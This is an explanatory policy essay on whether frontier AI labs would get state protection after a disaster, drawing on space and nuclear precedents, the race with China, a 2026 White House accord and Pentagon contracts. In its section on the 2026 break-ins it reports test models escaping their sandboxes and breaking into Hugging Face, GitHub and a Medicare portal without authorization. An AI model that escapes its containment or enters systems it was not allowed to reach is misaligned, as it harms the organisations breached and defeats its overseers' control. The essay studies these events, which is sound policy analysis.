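# Would Privately Run Frontier AI Get National-Priority Protection After a Disaster?

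## What protection meant for state programs, and how AI labs differ

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. The best known of these frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They sell chatbot subscriptions and coding tools to the public, and access to their models to businesses and government agencies. Governments controlled the development of earlier technologies of similar strategic importance much more closely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications as examples.

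Some of those earlier efforts were state programs, which a government owned, funded and ran through its own agency. Astronauts died in both the Apollo Moon program and the Space Shuttle program, and both programs flew again because the government wanted them to. National-priority protection means that the state lets an activity continue or resume after a disaster because it wants that activity. It is much less clear whether a private lab could expect the same.

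For AI, a disaster here means an event traced to an AI system that kills many people or does economic damage on a comparable scale. None had happened by early December 2026. The precedents killed fewer people. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, the loss of the shuttle Challenger killed seven in 1986, and a rocket crash at China's Xichang launch center in 1996 killed six by the official count. These cases show how governments behave after a handful of deaths, and they are a weaker guide to what governments would do after hundreds or thousands.

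### Protecting the work and protecting the company

A government can keep AI development going in the country without protecting a particular company's products, owners and customers. In a state program there is little difference between protecting the work and protecting the organization, because the government that wants the work also owns the organization doing it. A year after the Challenger disaster, with no shuttle flying, NASA said it had laid off none of its 22,800 employees, according to The Scientist's *NASA One Year After Challenger*.

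Once private firms are involved, a project can survive a disaster without its owner, or the owner without the project. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had two reactors, and one of them partially melted down in 1979. The undamaged one restarted in 1985, changed owners and supplied electricity until 2019, according to Physics Today. The sale may not have been a penalty for the accident, but the reactor was able to keep running without its original owner.

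The opposite happened with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. After a joint in one of its boosters failed and destroyed Challenger, shuttle flights stopped, but the company remained the supplier. The widow of the shuttle's pilot asked a federal court to end the company's booster contract and bar it from further shuttle work. In February 1988, when the shuttles had been grounded for two years, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed that request in *Smith v. Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1988) because she had no legal standing.

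### What carried state programs through

Six features helped state programs survive fatal accidents, though no program had all of them in equal measure.

Apollo had a declared national goal, a Moon landing before 1970, and the deaths became an argument for reaching it. The U.S. Senate committee that reviewed the fire wrote that the country's most fitting memorial to the crew would be "the success of the Apollo program". The committee concluded, in a report excerpted in NASA's *Effects of the Apollo 204 Accident on Schedule and Cost*, that the fire had made a landing before 1970 less likely but still possible.

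State programs also had a sponsor, a government agency that paid for the program, answered for it to the legislature and argued for its return after a disaster. The clearest example is the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors. By statute it has total responsibility for them, from research and design through operation to final disposal, according to its own annual account (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). At NASA, one official, Rear Admiral Richard Truly, led the shuttle's recovery for 31 of the 32 months between Challenger and the next flight. He dealt with the White House, Congress, industry and the press on the agency's behalf, according to Logsdon's *Return to Flight*.

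Congress kept funding NASA while the shuttle was grounded after the Challenger disaster, so the agency could pay its staff without flying. In *The 1988 Budget and the Future of the NASA Program*, Moore (1987) calculated for the Congressional Budget Office that Congress gave NASA $2.6 billion more than it had planned before the accident. Of that, $531 million covered the immediate consequences and $2.1 billion bought a replacement orbiter. The protection was uneven, since Moore also found that research projects that depended on shuttle flights were essentially on hold.

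The state was also hard to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, with some exceptions (Burrows 2008, *Federal Tort Claims Act*). One of them, the Feres doctrine, bars claims by military personnel for injuries incident to their service. The Challenger pilot was a Navy officer on loan to NASA, so the Florida court dismissed his widow's damages claims against the government. It did not extend that ruling to her damages claims against Morton Thiokol, so the government's immunity did not automatically protect its private supplier.

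Governments also had some control over information. On the night of the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's administrator, James Webb, told his associates that "this is an event that we have to control", and President Johnson agreed to let NASA run the investigation. After Challenger, President Reagan appointed an outside commission, and NASA had to share decisions about returning to flight with several advisory groups. NASA's planners had expected a delay of 18 months at worst. Logsdon thinks NASA and its contractors might have met that schedule if left alone, which suggests that losing control of the inquiry added more than a year to the delay. The longer delay may also have been safer.

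China went much further. On the day of the Xichang crash, a spokeswoman for the government aerospace agency said nobody had died, according to The Seattle Times' *China Rocket Crashes To Earth* (1996). The state news agency reported six dead and 57 injured about two weeks later, and no official publicly named any of the dead until 2012, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*. Rumors in the West put the toll as high as 500. In *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, Chen uses village populations and evacuation practice to argue that hundreds of deaths are very unlikely, but concedes that nobody has proved the official figure.

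Finally, the victims of the American accidents had mostly accepted the risk. The astronauts knew that spaceflight was dangerous, and the Florida court noted that Challenger's pilot had volunteered and competed for his position. Xichang doesn't fit this pattern well, because the blast damaged more than 80 local houses and the main witnesses heard that villagers were among the dead.

Even a protected program could lose its commercial side. Beijing could order its rockets to fly again, but it could not order foreign customers to use them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang*, the same type of rocket succeeded in eight of its next nine launches. But insurers required outside experts to review the failure investigation before they would cover the next launch. Two years later a US report accused China of acquiring sensitive technology through that investigation, Washington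 tightened its export controls, and China withdrew from the commercial launch market.

### Three Mile Island

State support does not guarantee survival, as American civilian nuclear power shows. The industry had several of the advantages listed above. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* explains that the federal government owned the nuclear fuel and oversaw the industry closely, and that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what companies would pay after a reactor accident. But private firms built and ran the power stations.

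The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the 1979 accident had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. Utilities nonetheless cancelled or suspended many projects, and no company started building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The Navy kept using nuclear power, and as of December 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had two more nuclear-powered aircraft carriers under construction.

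Analysts disagree about how much of the civilian decline to blame on the accident, but the timing supports those who doubt it was the main cause. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* questions the argument that the safety rules adopted afterward, and the lawsuits that came with them, made reactors too slow and expensive to build. The last construction start came two years before the accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 had happened before the accident. Gas was often cheaper, and construction was already running late.

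The comparison with the Navy is also loose, because the accident happened in a civilian plant rather than aboard a ship, but it points to a difference that matters for AI. Utilities buy reactors when they expect to sell the electricity at a profit, and after 1979 few did. The Navy wanted submarines that could stay submerged for months, and it had no cheaper way to get them. A cap on liability reduced what an accident would cost utilities, but it could not create demand for new reactors.

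### How the labs compare

The labs are owned very differently from NASA. Google is a publicly traded company that earns most of its money from advertising. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed in October to list on the Nasdaq exchange, and observers expect OpenAI to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public).

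AI labs' finances depend on continued sales and investor confidence. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A fifth of its revenue goes to Microsoft under a sharing agreement (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*). Anthropic is in better shape. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash. Those bills fall due over years and investors might well cover a gap, so a short halt would probably be survivable. A halt as long as the shuttle's would be much harder to survive, since no legislature has promised to pay the bills in the meantime.

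Set against the six features, the labs come out like this:

| Feature of state programs | Do frontier labs have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declared national goal | In part | Many people treat AI as a strategic asset, but that does not commit the country to any one lab |
| One sponsor agency | No | Several agencies buy from the labs or regulate them, and none answers for them |
| Public budget during a halt | No | Customers and investors pay, and both can leave |
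| Legal immunity | Mostly no | Injured people can sue a private company, with narrow defenses for work done to government order |
| Control over information | In part | Labs hold the technical records, but courts, regulators and reporters can press for them |
| Victims who accepted the risk | Mostly no | Bystanders could suffer much of the harm |

The first row is the most debatable. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, wrote in September that advanced AI had crossed a threshold from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset. If that is right, the case for protecting the work is fairly strong. The case for protecting any single company is much weaker, because a country with several frontier labs can lose one and still have the asset, whereas the United States had no other program that could replace Apollo.

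A company selling shares also has to tell investors what could go wrong, which limits its control over information before any accident happens. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The filing also listed the company's conflict with the Trump administration as a risk (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*), a disclosure about its own government that would be odd coming from a state program.

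### What would count as an answer

After a disaster, an observer could check whether labs stopped training new models, either on government orders or voluntarily, and how long any halt lasted. The observer could also check whether the firm responsible still had its products, owners and customers, say, three years later.

The precedents give a rough scale for the second question. China declared the Xichang site ready for normal operation about two weeks after the crash. The Senate's report on Apollo projected a delay of 17 or 18 months for the first crewed flight, while unmanned test flights continued. The shuttle returned to flight after 32 months, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted after about six years.

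A halt can also apply to only part of the work. After 1979, utilities started no new reactors but kept finishing those already begun, and the country had over 100 in service by 1990. Similarly, the government could ban training more capable AI models while leaving existing ones on sale. It could also take products off the market while allowing training to continue. The June 2026 directive, a Commerce Department export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, concerned existing models.

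The third question needs a strict reading, because a lab could cease to exist as a company while nearly everything else survived. Suppose a larger firm bought the lab's models and hired its researchers. The same people might be training the next model in the same building within weeks. On the definitions used here, the work would have been safe but the company would not.

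## The race with China as a reason to carry on

A president who wanted AI development to continue after a disaster would probably begin by arguing that the United States cannot halt it because China would overtake it. President Trump already uses this race argument against proposals much milder than a halt. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat".

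The argument for carrying on is that AI will determine which countries are powerful, China is close behind the United States, and a halt would bind only the United States. On this view, a halt would harm the country more than the risk of a second disaster would.

All four premises are about countries, and none mentions a company. Even if they are all true, the argument supports continuing the work but leaves open which firm does it.

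### The best case for racing on

The law professor Gilad Abiri, a critic of this position, sets out more of the reasoning behind Trump's slogan in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). On this view, a country should develop the most capable AI before its rival and lock in the lead before treaties can erode it, accepting some danger in the meantime. It can then impose safety rules from a position of strength. Abiri calls this "win first, tidy up later". Companies have encouraged the idea. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

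A disaster could strengthen this reasoning. Suppose a hostile group used AI agents to shut down hospitals in several states. The hospitals' defenders would want the best models immediately, and an American halt would deny them better ones without necessarily slowing the attackers. OpenAI made a related argument in July, after its own models broke into another company's systems, saying that models skilled at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

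Falling behind China could also be harder to reverse than an accident. After most accidents, even terrible ones, a government can compensate the victims, fix the fault and change the rules. A country that fell far behind in a technology that decides wars might never catch up. A president who believed this could reasonably accept a higher risk of another accident to avoid falling behind for good. Trump has gone further and suggested that winning would itself help address the dangers of AI.

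The race with China is a much stronger reason to carry on after some disasters than after others. If an American lab's model had caused the deaths by acting outside anyone's control, a more capable model from the same lab might be the next danger, and rushing to build it would make little sense as a defense.

### Whether AI decides national power

After a disaster, few people would doubt that AI is powerful, but they could still question whether a lead of a few months decides which country prevails.

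*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, builds on earlier work that splits the competition into five races. Countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, adopt AI across their economies, dominate the global market for AI technology and use AI in military and intelligence work. They also have to avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large disaster. A country could lead in the first race and trail in the others. Some analysts have also begun to doubt that any of the races has a recognizable finish line.

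The strength of this argument depends largely on whether there is a threshold beyond which nobody can catch the leader. If there is, a few months' lead could be worth almost any risk. If there isn't, a country that stopped for half a year would lose some sales and some military advantage, and could then try to win them back. Nobody knows which is true. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Someone who believes that has as much reason to worry about who gets there first as to slow down.

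### How close China is

The answer differs a lot depending on whether one compares models or the hardware behind them.

Chinese models appear to be close behind American ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but Abiri cites a Stanford report in which the gap shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that export controls and other US measures could leave Chinese models up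 to nine months behind.

These comparisons probably overstate China's position somewhat, because they use models that the public can test. In July OpenAI was testing a model more capable than the ones it had released. A small percentage gap on a benchmark can also hide a large difference in the cost of reaching those scores.

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China. The group counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. It estimated that Horinger's computing capacity equals about 81,000 of Nvidia's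 H100 chips, a common yardstick for comparing AI hardware. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000 chips. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three quarters by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

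The largest sites are a poor guide to national totals, since a lab can spread its work over several data centers. Chip production is a broader measure, and it supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, holding that even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because a hundredfold increase would more than close a 25-fold gap unless Nvidia's output also grew enormously. Nvidia also sells chips around the world, so its output isn't an American total.

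Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the United States has three leading labs, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead. Losing one lab in a disaster would therefore hurt the United States more than China. A company that had just caused a disaster may find this the most useful part of the race argument, because it is a reason to save that particular firm.

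How much these gaps matter after a disaster depends on how long the halt lasts. An 18-day halt, as long as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, would use up about a seventh of a four-month lead. A halt as long as the shuttle's 32 months would be more than three times as long as even a nine-month lead. This assumes that China would keep its present speed while the United States made no progress.

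### Whether China would stop too

That assumption may be wrong, because some of China's progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what those labs get from American sources, such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

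By that reasoning, the kind of halt matters. If American labs took their newest models off the market, Chinese labs would lose access to the models they learn most from. If American labs stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, Chinese labs could keep learning from those and would probably match them, though surpassing them would be harder.

Washington also partly controls how far China lags in AI hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the United States halted its own labs, the halt would not legally bind China, but Washington could still limit China's computing power by keeping its export controls in force.

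An agreement with China would change more, because neither country would gain on the other if both stopped. The race argument's main objection to a halt would then mostly disappear. In September, Amodei proposed common safety standards among democratic governments and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions as worried Americans, which would make a mutual slowdown easier.

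There are some signs of worry in Beijing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay does not commit anyone to stop developing AI, and a government that feared losing control of the technology might also decide to gain control of it before anyone else did.

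Each side would also have to believe the other had stopped. China's record of reporting accidents is discouraging, since officials first denied that anyone had died in the Xichang rocket crash. Epoch's work on Horinger suggests that outsiders could check some things. Its researchers saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and signs that fans were turning in satellite images, and concluded that the buildings were in use. Similar images might reveal that a data center had shut down completely, but they could not show whether a working one was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

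A disaster on American soil could make China more open to an agreement on AI or more eager to compete. If Chinese labs were building similar systems, the people running them would have a new reason to fear their own, and Beijing might agree to terms it had previously refused. It might also see a chance to take the lead while the United States investigated. The cause would probably matter a lot here too. A model escaping control is a problem both governments share, while an attack that Washington blamed on China would make an agreement much less likely.

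### The cost of stopping and the risk of a second disaster

Even someone who thinks China is close and will not stop has to compare two costs. A halt is worthwhile when

Δp × H > C(t)

where Δp is how much the halt lowers the chance of a second disaster, H is the harm that a second disaster would do, and C(t) is the cost of losing t months to China. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities, but they change with time in ways that matter. Investigators are likely to find the most obvious faults early, so the first weeks or months of a halt probably buy the largest reduction in risk. The cost to the race behaves differently. A few weeks cost little to a country with a lead of several months, and the cost rises sharply once the halt threatens to outlast the lead. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a short one.

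Apollo is the closest precedent, because NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. After the 1967 fire, NASA suspended crewed flights but continued unmanned tests. The race gave NASA a reason to resume crewed flights but had less influence on the decision to suspend them.

Right after a disaster, both Δp and H would look larger. Officials might not know what had gone wrong, or whether other companies' models had the same fault. If the fault turned out to be specific to one lab, the government could stop that lab and let the others continue. That would achieve most of the reduction in risk with little loss of ground in the race. This is the worst outcome the race argument can produce for the company, since officials could stop it and still say they were beating China.

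### Other conclusions from the same premises

The premises of the race argument are compatible with several policies besides leaving the labs alone, including some that would end a lab's independence.

One response to the race is to treat safety as part of winning it. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint, and the years of using it to a marathon in which the runners carry buckets of stones. Countries collect the benefits of AI over the whole marathon, and accidents reduce those benefits. A runner with a lighter load can overtake one who started ahead, so a nation that reached advanced AI second but managed its accidents better could end up benefiting more. Jackson thinks accidents are close to inevitable, drawing on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will fail in ways nobody foresees.

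Jackson's argument is a useful correction, but it covers only what the paper calls intermediate futures, where AI brings large benefits and accidents take away some of them. It does not apply if the country that wins the race gains an advantage that later accidents cannot undo. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical, and the accidents in the earlier work Jackson draws on would cost millions or billions of dollars but fall well short of a national catastrophe. Jackson does, however, expect the ability to withstand accidents to matter more as they get worse.

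Abiri attacks the race argument more directly, arguing that removing safety rules does not deliver the three things its supporters promise. The technological lead does not last, because AI capabilities spread within months. Rules do not necessarily slow companies down. A race without rules makes a country less safe, because it gives enemies better propaganda tools, makes biological weapons easier to build and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems that nobody can control.

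To show that rules can help innovation, Abiri cites a government pilot in which 67 percent of participants found that a risk management framework streamlined their work. Another study found that supervised trials of new products raised funding for financial technology firms by 15 percent. Neither is strong evidence about the effect of stopping a frontier lab for a year. Abiri's point about short leads can support either side. If the gap is only a few months, a long American halt would give China the lead. But if leads vanish that quickly, China's would too, and the United States could catch up after a halt. The point weakens the race argument mainly by making it less important to be ahead at any given moment.

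A government that accepts the race premises might instead tighten its own control. If AI decides national power, its most capable models are too important to leave to a company's judgment. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described this change in May, when a White House that had promised to free AI from government constraints was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models followed, a use of export controls that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called unprecedented. Nobody had died, but Garekar reports that the administration feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The president had told the industry not to slow down, but he was willing to take one company's best products off the market.

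The premises could also lead to a government takeover. After a disaster, officials could say that the work was too important to stop and too dangerous to leave with its owners. They could then merge the labs into one state program, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralized project, or give the lab's models and staff to a government contractor. Full national-priority protection would then apply to the work but not to the company.

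A milder policy would slow the American labs together while keeping them ahead of China. tilmanr and Schaeffer favor this if no deal with Beijing is possible, and they want to limit distillation so that Chinese labs cannot use the slowdown to catch up. The race is then a reason to deny China access to American models, and the lead gives the American labs time for safety work.

### What Americans tell pollsters

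Politicians choosing among these policies would face voters who were uneasy about AI even before any disaster. AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, published a poll of US adults on October 8, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent, including majorities of both parties, said AI development was too fast, and only 8 percent said it was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared that poll with four others.

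These numbers are evidence against the idea that the public would demand more AI after a disaster, but neither question asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to lead. The Quinnipiac figure also includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and people who worry about the distant future may still not accept a halt that shuts down the tools they use at work.

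Public unease had also led to little legislation. When ABC13 Houston published its account in September, lawmakers agreed that AI needed more guardrails, but even narrow attempts to impose them had failed over the years. Johnson spoke of one big meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, whose party takes control of Congress in January, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. Neither gave concrete steps, though a disaster would put pressure on both to do so.

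### The break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord

The race argument came closest to a real test in the summer and fall of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI said the models went to "extreme lengths" to find the solution to an exercise it had set them, and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

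The incident was one of several. A day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Australia's Medicare system. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own.

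By September, the president had evidence that AI agents could break into outside systems without being asked. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported Amodei's unusual call for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had signaled agreement. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if their models frightened them. Sacks also suggested they had a selfish motive, since they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

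That remark shows how little the companies were getting from the race argument. One of its main supporters in Washington assumed that injured parties could still sue the labs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to give the labs a liability shield. The government was encouraging the labs to keep going without promising to pay if something went wrong.

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that the president prefers for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should put in place:

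- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. For now, the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House has since set dates for hiring auditors, but the commitments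 are still voluntary. None of the four layers determines whether a company could keep operating after a disaster.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

By the tests set out earlier, both the work and the company survived the break-ins. On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced new products, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It did this despite a New York Times report that day that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The break-ins did set OpenAI back somewhat, since Altman said the company would delay selling shares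 to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

This is a weak guide to what would happen after a disaster. Hugging Face was a technology company that worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly praised the collaboration. Bereaved families would behave differently, and so would the lawyers and members of Congress speaking for them. The government could choose self-regulation in September with little difficulty because officials did not have to explain to anyone why the company responsible for a relative's death was still selling its products.

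In September, besides citing China, Trump defended his position by saying that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that won't happen". Many voters may have agreed, or at least had no deaths to point to as evidence against him. After a disaster, he could still argue that China would win if America stopped, but voters would have just seen one of those things happen.

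## Government contracts and how much each side depends on them

The race argument doesn't settle which company should carry on, whereas a government contract is with a specific company. If the military uses a lab's models for part of its work, the lab has a powerful customer with a reason to want it back in business after a disaster.

A supplier gains this kind of protection gradually, as an agency fits its daily work around the product. Staff learn to use it, other contractors build it into what they sell, and security officials clear it for sensitive systems. Replacing it would then take months and interrupt the work, so officials who rely on it object when someone proposes banning the supplier. A contract may also help in court, because the government contractor defense can protect companies sued for doing what the government directed.

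The military already has this problem with weapons. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes "vendor lock", in which a manufacturer keeps the maintenance and upgrade work because nobody else has the rights to do it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that a lack of rights to technical data had limited how the services could maintain the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others. Because aircraft stay in service for decades, the dependence can last that long.

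The strength of this protection for an AI lab depends on how much of the lab's revenue comes from the government and how long the government would need to switch suppliers. The larger the government's share, the more its money could help keep a halted lab in business. Officials would have a practical reason to defend the lab until they could replace it.

### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, chose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototype AI agents for a range of missions, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026). Anthropic's two-year agreement allowed the government to spend up to $200 million.

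Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to get an annual rate, then compares it with the agreement's annual value if the Pentagon spends the ceiling evenly over two years or all in a single year.

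| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate | Share if the Pentagon spends $100 million a year | Share if it spends $200 million in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $5.6 billion | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| April–June 2026 | $46.4 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| July–September 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% | 0.3% |

The agreement accounted for a small share of Anthropic's business when the company signed it, and within a year that share had fallen to about a twelfth of its original size. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, three times the agreement's ceiling. For OpenAI, an agreement of the same size would have equaled about 1.5 percent of its $13 billion revenue in 2025.

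Contracts this small could not fund a lab through a halt. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $190 million a day, so the entire two-year contract ceiling would cover roughly 25 hours. A halted lab could cut some of its computing spending, but not nearly enough for the contracts to sustain it. The extra $2.6 billion that Congress gave NASA after Challenger, in 1980s dollars, would cover Anthropic's expenses for about two weeks.

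The ceiling leaves out money that reaches the lab indirectly, through companies that use Anthropic's model, Claude, in their government work. Anthropic told a federal court that a full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The growth rates in the prospectus imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and about $50 billion for the year if the last quarter only matches the third. A loss of $3 billion would then be about 6 percent of the year's revenue. That is about 20 times the agreement's share, but a company growing this fast could absorb it.

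Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress the harm in a lawsuit. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon blacklisted it, but a court order was limiting the ban by then, so the growth doesn't show what a complete ban would have done. Nolan reported in October that the prospectus warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra protections in their contracts.

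### The dispute over what Claude could do

Anthropic looked like the lab best placed to benefit from government reliance. It says it was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, where it had supported the military since June 2024. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said its government customers had given it only positive feedback, apart from the argument over terms of use, and the government did not dispute this.

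That argument began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI had changed what a government could learn about its citizens in ways existing law did not address. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software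 could support.

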